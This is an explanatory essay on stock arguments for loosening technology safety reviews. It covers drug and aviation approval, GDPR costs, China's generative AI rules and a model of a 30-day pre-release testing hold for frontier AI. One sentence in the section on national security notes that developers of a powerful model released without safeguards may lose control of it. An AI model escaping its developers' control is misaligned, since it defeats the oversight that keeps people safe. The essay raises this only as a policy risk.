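# Arguments for Rolling Back Technology Safety Reviews, and What Happened Afterwards

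## What is a technology safety review, and what arguments are used to loosen one?

A technology safety review is an examination that a product or facility must pass before anyone may sell, use or operate it. Governments require one for a fairly small group of technologies, mainly those whose failures can kill people who cannot judge the risk themselves, such as airline passengers or patients taking a drug. Most other products can be sold without permission, and the law deals with any harm afterwards through lawsuits, recalls and fines. Legislators are now also debating whether to require permission for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time.

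Reviews cost time and money, and companies, legislators and sometimes patients press to loosen them. A rollback is any change that removes, shortens or delegates a safety review, cuts its funding, or demands more proof before a regulator may act. Campaigns for rollbacks tend to use three arguments: that a review lets a rival firm or country get ahead (the competitor argument), that nobody has shown that the harm is real (the no-evidence argument), and that delay or refusal does more harm than the review prevents (the cost-of-caution argument).

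### How a review before use works

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of each new aircraft type, its production, and each aircraft before it enters service. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each new drug as safe and effective before a company may sell it across state lines. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license each commercial nuclear reactor before its owner may build or run it.

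Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the FAA separately checks an aircraft's design, its production and each individual aircraft. It issues a type certificate for a design once it finds that the aircraft performs properly and meets the agency's minimum standards. The FAA may run tests itself or require the applicant to run them. It then grants a production certificate if it finds that copies will conform to the approved design. A particular aircraft receives an airworthiness certificate if it conforms to that design and an inspection shows it is in condition for safe operation.

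Drug approval relies more on documents. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section requires the maker to submit full reports of its safety and effectiveness investigations, along with the drug's components, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The government then has 180 days from filing, or longer if both sides agree, to approve the application or offer the maker a hearing on whether to approve it.

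These procedures depend on who has the burden of proof. Under drug law, a company must run trials before it can sell a drug. For most industrial chemicals in the workplace, the regulator must show danger before it can set a limit. When there is little evidence, the side with the burden loses, so a small change in this rule can matter more than a large change in an agency's staff or procedures.

### Two ways for a reviewer to be wrong

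A reviewer can let through something harmful, which is a false approval, or block or delay something beneficial, which is a false rejection. No review avoids both errors. Unless the reviewer learns more from each application, a stricter test reduces false approvals but adds false rejections, and a looser test does the reverse.

Victims of a false approval are often easier to identify than victims of a delay. Suppose a disease kills 20,000 people a year, and a new drug would save 2,000 of them while killing 50 through a rare side effect. If the agency approves the drug, the 50 can be identified from their medical records, and their relatives can testify before a legislature. If the agency takes an extra year, 2,000 people die who would have lived, but nobody can tell which of the 20,000 they were, so their families do not know that the drug would have saved them. Some victims of false approval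 are also hard to identify. When a drug slightly raises the rate of a common illness such as heart attack, only a comparison of large groups of patients will reveal the harm.

Officials have a reason to be too strict, since the public will blame them for a crash or a poisoning but rarely for a delay. They also face pressure to be too lenient, because a company waiting for approval knows exactly what each month of delay costs and can afford lobbyists, while the people a bad product would injure do not yet know who they are. Over time, this pressure can lead to capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. An agency may be overcautious on one application and captured on another, so finding either problem does not settle whether its reviews are too strict overall.

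### The forms a rollback takes

Few rollbacks abolish a review outright. There are seven common forms, and they differ in how easily an outsider can notice them.

- Repeal is the plainest. A legislature or agency ends the review, or exempts a class of products from it.
- Delegation lets a manufacturer's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. American aviation law provides for it, although makers of large airliners must still give the FAA certain safety-critical information whatever the agency has delegated.
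- A review deadline fixes the time within which the regulator must decide. The 180-day rule for drugs is one example. Aviation law also calls for a process that passes overdue certification milestones up to managers at the FAA and at the applicant.
- Budget cuts leave the legal duty in place and remove the people who perform it.
- A higher bar of evidence obliges the regulator to prove more before it may act, which shifts the burden of proof.
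- An expiry date ends a rule automatically unless legislators renew it. A minor instance is the yearly report on certification appeals that the FAA owed Congress only through 2025.
- Overriding state law happens when a national legislature forbids states to set their own requirements. It loosens oversight where the state's review was the stricter one or the only one, and may simply remove duplication where a national review of equal strength exists.

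These ways of loosening a review interact. A deadline may only speed up paperwork in an agency with enough reviewers, but the same deadline after a budget cut forces each reviewer to examine less. The effect of delegation likewise depends on how many people the regulator keeps to check the delegated work. A reform's name is therefore a poor guide to its effect, and a change that looks like a rollback on paper can leave a review no weaker than before.

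### The three arguments as their holders make them

People who use the competitor argument start with a country or company that already has a lead. They argue that a review delays its products, so rivals who face no such delay reach customers first. Those rivals then earn the revenue that pays for the next generation of products, attract the best engineers and set the standards that others must follow, so a year's delay may cost far more than a year's sales. Where the rival is a hostile state, the lead also has military value. They also argue that if the rival takes less care, the dangerous version of the technology will arrive anyway, controlled by people less likely to manage it well.

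The no-evidence argument rests on the principle that a government should not burden people on the basis of conjecture. Its proponents say that the burdens of a review are certain, while the harms its defenders point to are conjectural. Nobody can prove that a product will never hurt anyone, they argue, so an agency that required such proof could block anything it liked. They conclude that the government should wait for evidence of harm and then act on it.

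The cost-of-caution argument is that safety reviews, though meant to save lives, also cause deaths by delaying new technology. Proponents argue that patients die while a useful drug awaits approval, that an older and more dangerous machine stays in service while its replacement is under review, or that a coal plant keeps running because nobody could license the reactor that would have replaced it. They say agencies count the deaths their reviews prevent but ignore those caused by the delay.

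All three arguments can be sincere and, in a particular case, correct. They also recur very regularly across industries that have little else in common, which raises the question of how much weight a familiar argument deserves.

### Hirschman's scheme

The economist Albert O. Hirschman gave the best-known account of stock arguments against reform in his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which built on an earlier lecture. The lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988), examined opposition to civil rights after the French Revolution, to wider voting rights in the nineteenth century and to the welfare state in the twentieth, and identified three recurring objections. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters intend. The futility thesis holds that it will change nothing important. The jeopardy thesis holds that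 the reform, though perhaps desirable in itself, will cost too much or endanger something society has already achieved.

Hirschman explained the pattern by arguing that opponents of a popular reform face a public that approves of its goal, so they tend to endorse the goal and attack the means. Critics of safety reviews are in much the same position, since hardly anyone opposes making aircraft safe.

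The cost-of-caution argument is a perversity thesis, claiming that a rule meant to save lives causes deaths. Hirschman reserved the term "perversity" for policies that push society in the wrong direction, not those that merely have side effects or fall short. He noted that some drivers who wear seat belts may take more risks and cause extra accidents, but thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. In most such cases, he argued, "some positive margin survives" the side effect. A critic who finds patients harmed by a drug delay therefore still has to show that the review harms more people than it protects.

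The competitor argument is a jeopardy thesis. People who make it can accept that a review is worth having but say it endangers a lead in industry or defense. Hirschman considered jeopardy less persuasive than perversity because listeners must weigh unlike things, here lives against market share or military advantage. Speakers who use the competitor argument often avoid this difficulty by also claiming futility ("others will build it anyway") or perversity ("others will build it less safely"). The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, pointed out that jeopardy starts to look like perversity once people describe the goal abstractly enough. A lost export market is a side cost of aircraft certification if the goal is safe aircraft, but it can make the whole policy seem self-defeating if the goal is national welfare. Much disagreement over competitors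 depends on which goal the speaker has in mind.

The no-evidence argument fits Hirschman's scheme poorly. People who raise any of his three objections accept that a problem exists and dispute the remedy, whereas people who say there is no evidence of harm dispute that the problem exists, or at least that anyone has established it. Futility comes closest, since reviewing a harmless product would achieve nothing, but the futility thesis concerns a problem that survives every attempt to solve it. Separate research on how industries contest science describes the no-evidence argument better.

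### Manufactured doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt*, Oreskes and Conway (2010) traced organized efforts to dispute scientific findings on the environment and health. In their account of the ozone layer, industry representatives and other skeptics doubted that depletion was real, argued that it was real but inconsequential, or blamed it on volcanoes. All three positions supported the conclusion that governments should not yet regulate. Oreskes and Conway also write that some of the same scientists and advisers took part in disputes over smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming.

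In *Science for Sale*, the epidemiologist David Michaels (2020), who ran the American workplace safety agency under President Obama, called the practice "manufacturing doubt". He argued that companies prefer to debate the science because that is easier than debating the policy. In his account, the campaigns rarely win in the end, but they delay a decision, and the company earns money in the meantime. He described consultants who review the published studies and decide how much weight each deserves, and who produce risk assessments that show danger only at exposures far above the usual ones. They also obtain the raw data from a damaging study and reanalyze it with different assumptions until the effect disappears.

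Michaels thought it was generally difficult to do the reverse and turn a study that found nothing into one that found harm. That seems too generous to the other side of these disputes, because an analyst who tests enough subgroups will usually find an alarming result in one of them by chance. To guard against both abuses, researchers should commit to a method before they see the data.

His most detailed example concerns beryllium, a light metal that nuclear weapons plants use and that can cause a sometimes fatal lung disease. Michaels recalled in Nieman Reports that when he became the chief safety officer of the nuclear weapons complex in 1998, the exposure limit was about 50 years old and widely thought inadequate. One accountant had fallen ill after working a few weeks a year in an office near beryllium work. The industry hired a consulting firm, and scientists associated with the industry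 and the firm published papers suggesting that particle size, surface area or number might matter more than previously assumed, or that skin contact might play a part. They accepted that the existing limit did not protect workers but concluded that a new one required more research. The Department of Energy still cut the permitted exposure to a tenth of the old limit, but only for nuclear weapons workers. The agency responsible for private workplaces had announced a similar rule in 1998 but dropped it from its agenda after the change of administration in 2001.

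This dispute was over an exposure limit, where the regulator carried the burden of proof, so "more research" could work as a reason for delay. In a review before use, the same uncertainty would have counted against the maker. Michaels was also a participant in the dispute. He issued the rule he defends and has spent much of his career opposing the firms he describes. The industry's scientists might describe the dispute differently, though the concession that the old limit was not protective would still be awkward for them.

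One serious objection to the idea of manufactured doubt is that the charge can silence honest critics. Schachtman Law's *Manufacturing Consent*, a post on a lawyer's blog, cites the sociologist Robert Merton, who counted "organized skepticism" among the norms of science, and calls the attempt to squelch dissent in this way unscientific. Michaels acknowledged that studies by industry consultants are not necessarily wrong, but he also wrote that regulators should discard reviews by consultants whose business is to supply a sponsor's conclusions. If regulators applied that rule to all company-funded evidence, they would have to discard the studies that drug makers submit, on which the American system of drug approval relies. The maker's duty to hand over full reports protects the FDA by letting its reviewers check the conclusions. Who paid for a study is a good reason to examine it closely,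 but regulators should judge the study by what that examination finds.

### Why a stock argument may still be true

Hirschman hoped that his catalogue would create a presumption against the arguments in it, because people had used the same three objections against so many different reforms that they could hardly have reached them each time by looking at the facts. This is a reasonable basis for giving less weight to a stock argument that is merely asserted, but it doesn't show whether the argument is correct in a particular case. Hirschman told his audience that there is "no denying" that perverse effects occur, though he said they are rarer than people claim. In his review of the book, *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991), the political theorist John Dunn observed that the three objections are easy to misapply and sometimes carry urgent practical warnings. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790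 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy and bloodshed, and Dunn noted that he was right in the short term.

Thirty years later, Sunstein revisited the scheme and reached a similar view, with more emphasis on evidence. He found that people often advance the three theses as speculation, and suggested that they do so partly because they want them to be true. His test case was the "nudge", a policy such as a reminder or a default option that steers people without compelling them. Sunstein had helped popularize nudges and was defending his own program, but he also reported results against it. Some nudges have no measurable effect, some sacrifice other values, and a few make the problem worse. He concluded that researchers should treat each thesis as a hypothesis and test it.

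He also warned that a large benefit can look misleadingly small beside a much larger total. An antismoking measure that prevented 1,000 early deaths a year would barely reduce the roughly 480,000 that smoking causes annually in the United States, so a critic could call it futile. At the usual official valuation of about $10 million per life, it would be worth $10 billion a year. Similarly, a rollback that caused 1,000 deaths could look insignificant beside a large total.

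One of Hirschman's reasons for doubting perversity is weaker for safety reviews than for most policies. He argued that governments make policy in small, repeated steps, so officials can notice a perverse effect and correct it. He had also seen commentators wrongly conclude that a policy had backfired. Most local accounts of a 1936 Colombian land reform held that it had only driven tenants off the land, but when he went through the record he found that it had achieved a good deal. Officials can only correct harm that someone notices, though, and the victims of false rejection are hard to notice. A review could cause more deaths than it prevents for years without producing an event that anyone would investigate. Of the three arguments for loosening reviews, cost of caution is probably the one that could most easily be true without officials learning of it, which is a reason to look for evidence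 on both sides.

### The stock arguments of reformers

People who defend or propose safety reviews also have recurring arguments. Hirschman added a chapter on progressive rhetoric to his book, and in a later essay for *The American Prospect* he listed three arguments that he advised reformers to use sparingly or drop. One is that disaster will follow unless the government acts at once. Another is that history is moving toward the reform, so resistance is pointless. The last is that the reform will support every earlier achievement and conflict with none.

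All three are easy to find in defenses of a review. A defender may say that the next accident will be a catastrophe, that every mature industry ends up with a regulator, or that we don't have to choose between safety and innovation. Hirschman thought the last claim was the most tempting and in some ways the most dangerous, because reformers who believe a policy has no drawbacks are unprepared when drawbacks appear, and may turn against whatever stands in their way. He recommended that reformers look for the damage their proposals might do, but not endlessly, since nobody can foresee every side effect and fear of them can keep reformers from acting.

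Sunstein described another stock argument, which he called the argument from distraction, that a modest reform is harmful because it uses up the support a stronger one needs. Advocates of strict reviews can make this argument against any voluntary or delegated scheme. It may sometimes be true, but Sunstein found very little evidence for it in the debates he examined, and he thought a modest step could as easily prepare the way for a larger one. He also cautioned against assuming that a reform is good because companies dislike it. A company may oppose a review because the review would expose a dangerous product or because the review is badly designed, and its opposition looks the same in both cases.

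### Four questions to ask of a rollback

Familiarity cannot show whether an argument is true, so we have to test it against the record of past rollbacks. The main obstacle, as Sunstein noted, is that history happens only once and nobody can run a randomized trial of a country's laws. Four questions make the record easier to interpret.

If advocates of loosening a review promise a benefit in advance, such as faster approvals, lower prices or a larger share of the world market, later observers can check whether it materialized. Without such a promise, supporters can point to whatever happened to improve.

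Loosening a safety review may not bring the benefit people wanted. Approvals may speed up without patients becoming healthier, and a manufacturer may save money without gaining on its rivals. Advocates tend to stop at these intermediate results, which are usually easier to measure.

To tell whether a rollback increased harm, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Comparing the years before and after can mislead in either direction. If a technology is getting safer for other reasons, accidents may fall after a rollback even if they would have fallen further without it. If people use the technology more, accidents may rise even though each use is as safe as before. A rollback can also weaken the inspections that discover harm, so that recorded harm falls while the danger grows.

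The later restoration of a rule is some evidence that loosening it went wrong. Legislators who tighten a review again have usually concluded that something did, and they had access to more detail than most outsiders. But a single disaster with identifiable victims can lead them to restore a rule even if the rollback did more good than harm, and a rollback may last for decades if nobody can identify its victims.

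## Does a safety review hand the lead to competitors?

The argument that safety reviews help competitors starts from the fact that reviews take time and money. Small companies tend to suffer most, since a test program or a specialist lawyer costs about as much for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a million.

It is harder to show that a company delayed by a review cannot catch up later. Besides earning revenue sooner, the first company gains customers who build their own work around its product and find it expensive to switch. In some technologies the product is also a tool for making the next one, so a small head start can grow. Under these conditions, a delay of a few months could decide who leads for years.

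### What Europe's data protection law cost

Economists have closely studied the costs of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them, requires companies to audit and protect that data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 20 million euros, whichever is greater. GDPR raises the cost of launching a product, which is the concern behind the argument that safety reviews help competitors, but it is not a safety review because companies don't need permission before they launch.

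Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell almost as steeply. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches in general will also prevent some successful apps, and nobody can identify which ones.

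Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, disputed the size of this effect. Apple's app store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, and it had lost nearly as many before. Google was carrying out its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and its store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, about two months before the law took effect. Kollnig and Binns accepted that GDPR may have made some apps unviable, and a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues supports this. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably drove out some apps, but the figure of one third seems to include many that Google removed in its purge.

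The evidence on investment is stronger. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European technology start-ups with American ones and found that the European ones raised less money in fewer deals after 2018. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of the field, puts the fall in the number of deals at 26 percent. A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated the investors by nationality. European deals led by American investors fell by about 21 percent, while those led by European investors fell by about 13 percent, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no change. American investors also joined more deals as junior partners to European investors, so some of their money still reached European start-ups.

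These comparisons use American start-ups as the benchmark. If some of the money that left Europe went to America, that money appears twice in the gap between them, as a European loss and an American gain. The gap would then overstate the harm to Europe, but it is still what matters to someone worried about Europe's position relative to America.

Johnson also reports an estimate that GDPR acted like a 20 percent tax on storing data, and evidence that it hurt small firms more than large ones. Studies of its effect on innovation disagree more. Johnson warns that researchers struggle to find unaffected companies to compare against, since many firms outside Europe changed their practices too. *Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) found a 12 percent fall in the European page views and revenue that an analytics service recorded for 1,084 firms, but part of that fall could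 be missing data, because the service stops recording visitors who refuse consent.

### When only one side bears the cost

A rule can raise a company's costs without helping its rivals. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) point out in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* that the competitive effect comes from differences between the rules that competing firms face. If both firms face the same rule, it raises costs for both and neither gains an advantage. GDPR, for example, applies to any company that handles the data of EU residents, wherever it is based. Reviews tied to a sale often work the same way. Boeing and its European rival Airbus both need American approval for the airliners they sell to American airlines.

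A safety review that every company must pass before selling in a country puts domestic companies at a disadvantage mainly when they earn much more of their revenue there than their rivals do, or when they must wait for approval at home before selling in countries with looser requirements. A rule about how companies develop technology, by contrast, binds domestic developers but not foreign ones. People who argue that safety reviews help competitors rarely say which type of rule they mean, even though the strength of their argument depends on it.

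### Abiri's three premises

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) opposes the politicians and companies that often cite competition with China as a reason for light regulation of artificial intelligence. His breakdown of their argument is useful whichever side one takes. He argues that a country can gain security by giving up safety rules only if its lead lasts, the rules slow development substantially, and the speed gained improves security on balance.

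Abiri relies on Stanford University's 2025 AI Index to assess whether a lead lasts. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 percent on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gives the better answer. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7 percent. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI as China and had attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, published research, leaks and the movement of researchers between companies and countries.

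Abiri's evidence is narrower than his conclusion. He also cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 on a standard exam for language models, but two models that can answer nearly every question will get similar scores even if one is more capable. His figures also stop in February 2025. According to Sheehan's *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), American companies had regained some of their advantage by June 2026.

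A lead can last even if rivals copy all of the leader's products. Suppose a rival needs six months to match each new model and the leader releases a better one every five months. The rival matches every model but never has the best one on the market. Abiri shows that any one advance spreads quickly, which makes it unrealistic to expect a permanent monopoly on it. But a leader who stays ahead only by moving fast has more reason to worry about a month's delay.

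### A 30-day hold in numbers

The effect of a one-month delay depends on what the company can do while it waits. Suppose a leading company and its rival each release a new model every six months, and the rival reaches each level of ability some time after the leader. The leader's government then requires a 30-day hold before each release, while the rival faces no hold.

If the hold delays only the release, the leader's engineers can work on the next model while officials test the finished one. Every release comes out a month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the hold also delays the start of work on the next model, each model adds another month, and the tenth release comes out ten months late.

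| Lead before the hold | Lead if only release waits | Lead at the third release if development waits too | When the lead is gone if development waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | None | Third release, after 21 months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 9 months | Twelfth release, after 7 years |

Most real cases would fall in between. If *L* is the original lead in months, *h* the length of the hold, and *s* the share of each hold that pushes back work on the next model, then:

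lead at release *n* = *L* − *h* − *s* × *h* × (*n* − 1)

If a hold lasts one month and a quarter of it spills over, a three-month lead lasts until the ninth release, almost five years later. A company with a long lead can tolerate a short hold under nearly any assumption, but one with a short lead should care mostly about *s*.

The value of *s* depends partly on how the company works and partly on how the government drafts the rule. A hold delays only the release if a separate team deals with the testers, the company has enough money to wait for the sales, and the rule lets it use the new model internally. The hold also delays development if the engineers who answer the testers' questions would otherwise be building the next model, if that model depends on revenue or user feedback from this one, or if the rule forbids internal use until the tests are over. A government that wants a review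 without losing much speed can therefore test early versions during development, or restrict public sale but not research.

The length of the hold matters too. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary program in which the American government tests powerful models 30 days before release. Sheehan reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. In the example above, a 90-day hold would erase a three-month lead at the first release, even if development never paused.

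The example assumes that the rival does not react, so it probably overstates the harm of the hold. A rival that catches up partly by studying the leader's products has to wait for those products to come out, so a hold on release slows the rival as well. The rival's government may also impose a hold, in which case only the difference between the two matters. But a review that finds a serious fault may add months of work. The company would have had to fix some of those faults, but not all, after customers found them.

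### China's rules on generative AI

China is a rare case of a country regulating a technology while trying to catch up in it. In 2023 its government issued rules for generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request. Companies must register a model and test it before they release it to the public. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes tests with thousands of questions on "sensitive" political and social topics, from subversion of the state to age discrimination. A model must give the "correct" answer to at least 90 percent of them. Companies must also screen their training data.

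The rules slowed companies down at first. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and moved to industrial uses. Abiri cites a delay of about six months for the search company Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. Chinese developers later largely caught up with American ones. When the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 that it could compete with the leading American models, American technology companies lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value.

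This is good evidence against the claim that a country with a binding review before release must fall behind. The review may still have slowed Chinese companies, since nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it. Sheehan says that the rules did not cause China to catch up, and that access to capital, research talent and computing power matters far more than policy. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and its large technology companies can afford to build at scale. He says American companies later regained ground because they have much more money and computing power.

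The Chinese government also loosened its own proposed AI rules. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes an April 2023 draft that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, a standard nobody could meet. Scholars objected in public, companies including Baidu lobbied in private, and the final version in July was milder. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Chinese leaders relax control when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. If that is correct, Beijing partly accepted the competitor argument, and Chinese developers did their catching up under rules it had softened to help them.

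Approvals sped up. Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the regulator between mid-August 2023, when the rules took effect, and the end of that year, or about 14 a month. In 2024 they filed 238, or about 20 a month. Sheehan credits some of the improvement to regulators who met companies often and came to understand the technology. The design of the rules also helped, because the duty applied to public release and companies could keep developing models while they waited, as in the less disruptive version of the hold in the example above.

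The tests mostly served censorship. We can learn from them how much a review can burden a developer, but very little about whether a review of dangerous abilities would find anything or how long it would take.

### What environmental rules did to competitiveness

Economists have studied the same worry about environmental rules for decades. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict rules push polluting industries to countries with lax ones. The economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that strict rules can instead make companies more competitive. A rule may force a company to look for savings in energy or materials that it had overlooked, and these may exceed the cost of complying. A rule that applies to everyone also forces a company to try a cleaner process it had put off for fear that others would copy what it learned. If other countries later adopt similar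 rules, the company already has the technology to sell them.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed studies of the rules' effects and found support for parts of both theories. Strict rules reduced trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affected where companies put their plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with general trends in production. The rules also led companies to invent cleaner technology, but the gains did not appear large enough to cover the costs. Porter and van der Linde seem to have been right that regulation prompts invention, but too optimistic about how often it pays for itself.

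Abiri is even more hopeful, writing that an analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules consistently drive innovation. He cites *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018), but that paper covers 103 publications, and its most common result is no statistically significant effect, although positive effects are more likely for countries than for single firms. The number 58 matches a different analysis, *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which looked only at green innovation. A rule that leads a company to invent a better smokestack filter can still reduce its sales.

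Abiri's example from finance has a similar weakness, because it shows only that one form of review is faster than another. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies try out new products under supervision, and it cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent compared with the regulator's ordinary procedure. Abiri offers this as proof that regulation can speed up innovation. He concedes that badly designed rules can be a heavy burden, and says that complying with the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost banks more than $50 billion a year.

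The environmental research compares many industries over many years and mostly finds modest losses, but most of it concerns limits on factory pollution. A manufacturer can usually keep selling while it installs a filter, whereas a safety review stops sales until the product is approved. The closest parallel in the literature is a study of American cement plants that Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe. After Congress tightened the clean air law in 1990, the running costs of existing plants did not change, but certification and testing requirements added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new plant. Such a rule may mainly benefit companies already in the market, which have less to fear from newcomers. Large companies therefore sometimes have reason to welcome a review, and small ones have reason to fear it even if no foreign rival exists.

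### Forecast costs and actual costs

Arguments over a proposed review depend on forecasts of its cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared American agencies' cost forecasts for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with the actual costs. The forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. One often-cited case is the 1990 program to cut sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Early industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 per ton, but permits to emit a ton were trading at about $150 when the paper was written.

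When rules cost less than expected, the usual explanation is that companies find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. Harrington and colleagues found evidence for this, but they also found that some rules cost less because they removed less pollution than expected, so the agencies had overestimated the benefits too.

Counting how often forecasts were too high can also mislead. If nine rules cost $90 million each and a tenth costs $190 million, the average is $100 million. An unbiased forecaster who cannot tell in advance which rule will be the expensive one would predict $100 million for each, and would be too high nine times out of ten.

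The larger limit here is that Harrington and colleagues counted only direct costs, such as equipment and staff. They left out discouraged investment and slower innovation, the effects that the competitor argument relies on, because nobody had good figures for individual rules. Their work gives a reason to doubt an alarming estimate of what a new review's tests will cost, but it doesn't measure what a year's delay would be worth to a rival.

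### Whether the speed improves security

Abiri's last premise concerns what a country gains by being first. Its supporters make a serious case that a state with clearly better weapons and intelligence can deter an attack without fighting, and that if AI improves cyber operations and military planning, the first country to have it may use each advantage to gain the next. Abiri replies that a country that races without safeguards creates new dangers for itself. Hackers can use a powerful model released without safeguards, rivals can steal or copy it, and in the longer term its developers may lose control of it. An intruder has already obtained details of OpenAI's internal work on AI, in a 2023 breach.

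No study settles this, because doing so would require knowing what a rival would have done with the lead and which dangers the review would have caught. But the argument that reviews hand over the lead is weaker when they delay public release rather than development, because a government that wants a model for its own defense can use it while the public waits. If the model is very good at finding flaws in software, the wait may help, because defenders can repair the flaws before attackers get the same tool. Sheehan notes that worry about this ability in Anthropic's model Mythos motivated the American testing order.

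A delay in development is a harder case. If a hostile state will have the same ability in three months whatever anyone else does, losing a month of research leaves less time to prepare, and a review that finds nothing has made the country less safe. Whether to accept that risk depends on how likely the review is to find a fault and how much damage the fault would do if the review missed it.

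## When does caution itself cost lives?

The argument that caution can lead to deaths is the strongest of the three when researchers can measure the harm from delay. In these cases, people can die because a review is too slow or because it is too lax, so the tradeoff isn't between lives and market share. If patients in one country already take a drug that regulators in another are still reviewing, researchers can estimate how many people the wait has harmed. The argument is much weaker when the benefit is only a forecast.

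### The drug lag

In the 1990s the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, ran newspaper advertisements against the FDA. The trade publication BioWorld reported at the time on one in the *Wall Street Journal* that showed tombstones. Its headline compared the agency with murderers and drunk drivers and ended, "If the FDA kills you, it's just being cautious." Below it the group listed drugs and devices stuck in FDA review that it called lifesaving. The Cry Wolf Project quotes another passage, about Americans who had "died in agony from a disease other nations controlled for years."

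That passage refers to the drug lag, the idea that strict U.S. rules made Americans wait longer than Europeans for new medicines. The pharmacologist William Wardell had documented it two decades earlier. In *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), the political scientist Seidman recounted that Wardell compared the drugs that companies introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found the United States well behind. Wardell then reviewed the medical evidence on most of the missing drugs and generally concluded that American patients should have had them. Britain had suffered somewhat more from side effects, but he judged that it had gained more from having effective drugs sooner.

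The FDA at first denied that there was a problem. At Senate hearings in 1973, one of its officials testified that American doctors could treat every condition as safely and effectively as doctors anywhere. A year later, the head of its drug bureau accepted that some foreign drugs were better or safer, but he called some lag the inevitable result of the standards in American law. Part of the lag also came from a single skeptical official who had been able to block heart drugs, according to FDA staff who spoke to Seidman. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

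The lag also protected some patients. The British drugs that critics cited at the hearings included practolol, a heart medicine. British doctors later linked it to serious damage to the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug law

The American rules dated from 1962. Until then a company had to give the FDA evidence that a drug was safe, and could start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days. Congress tightened the law after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects abroad. The new law required companies to show in controlled trials that a drug worked, gave the FDA supervision of tests on people, restricted advertising claims and ended automatic approval.

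New drugs then became much rarer. Companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (compounds nobody had sold before) in the United States from 1957 to 1961, 93 in the next five years, and 76 in the five after that.

In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated how much of this fall the law had caused. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he modelled how the number of new drugs followed earlier changes in demand, such as changes in the number of prescriptions. He used that relationship to predict how many drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He concluded that the law had caused the entire fall.

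He also estimated what the law was worth to consumers. He reasoned that if doctors before 1962 had often been misled into prescribing useless drugs, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned which ones didn't work. He compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little change, so he concluded that the law could not have prevented much waste. By his estimate, it saved consumers about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs. It cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million through higher prices.

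These figures measure money, whereas the advertisements were about deaths. Peltzman was far more tentative about safety. He thought the most cautious conclusion was that the law had so far neither made drugs significantly safer nor blocked any extraordinary advance. But he argued that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide in return for faster access to major new treatments.

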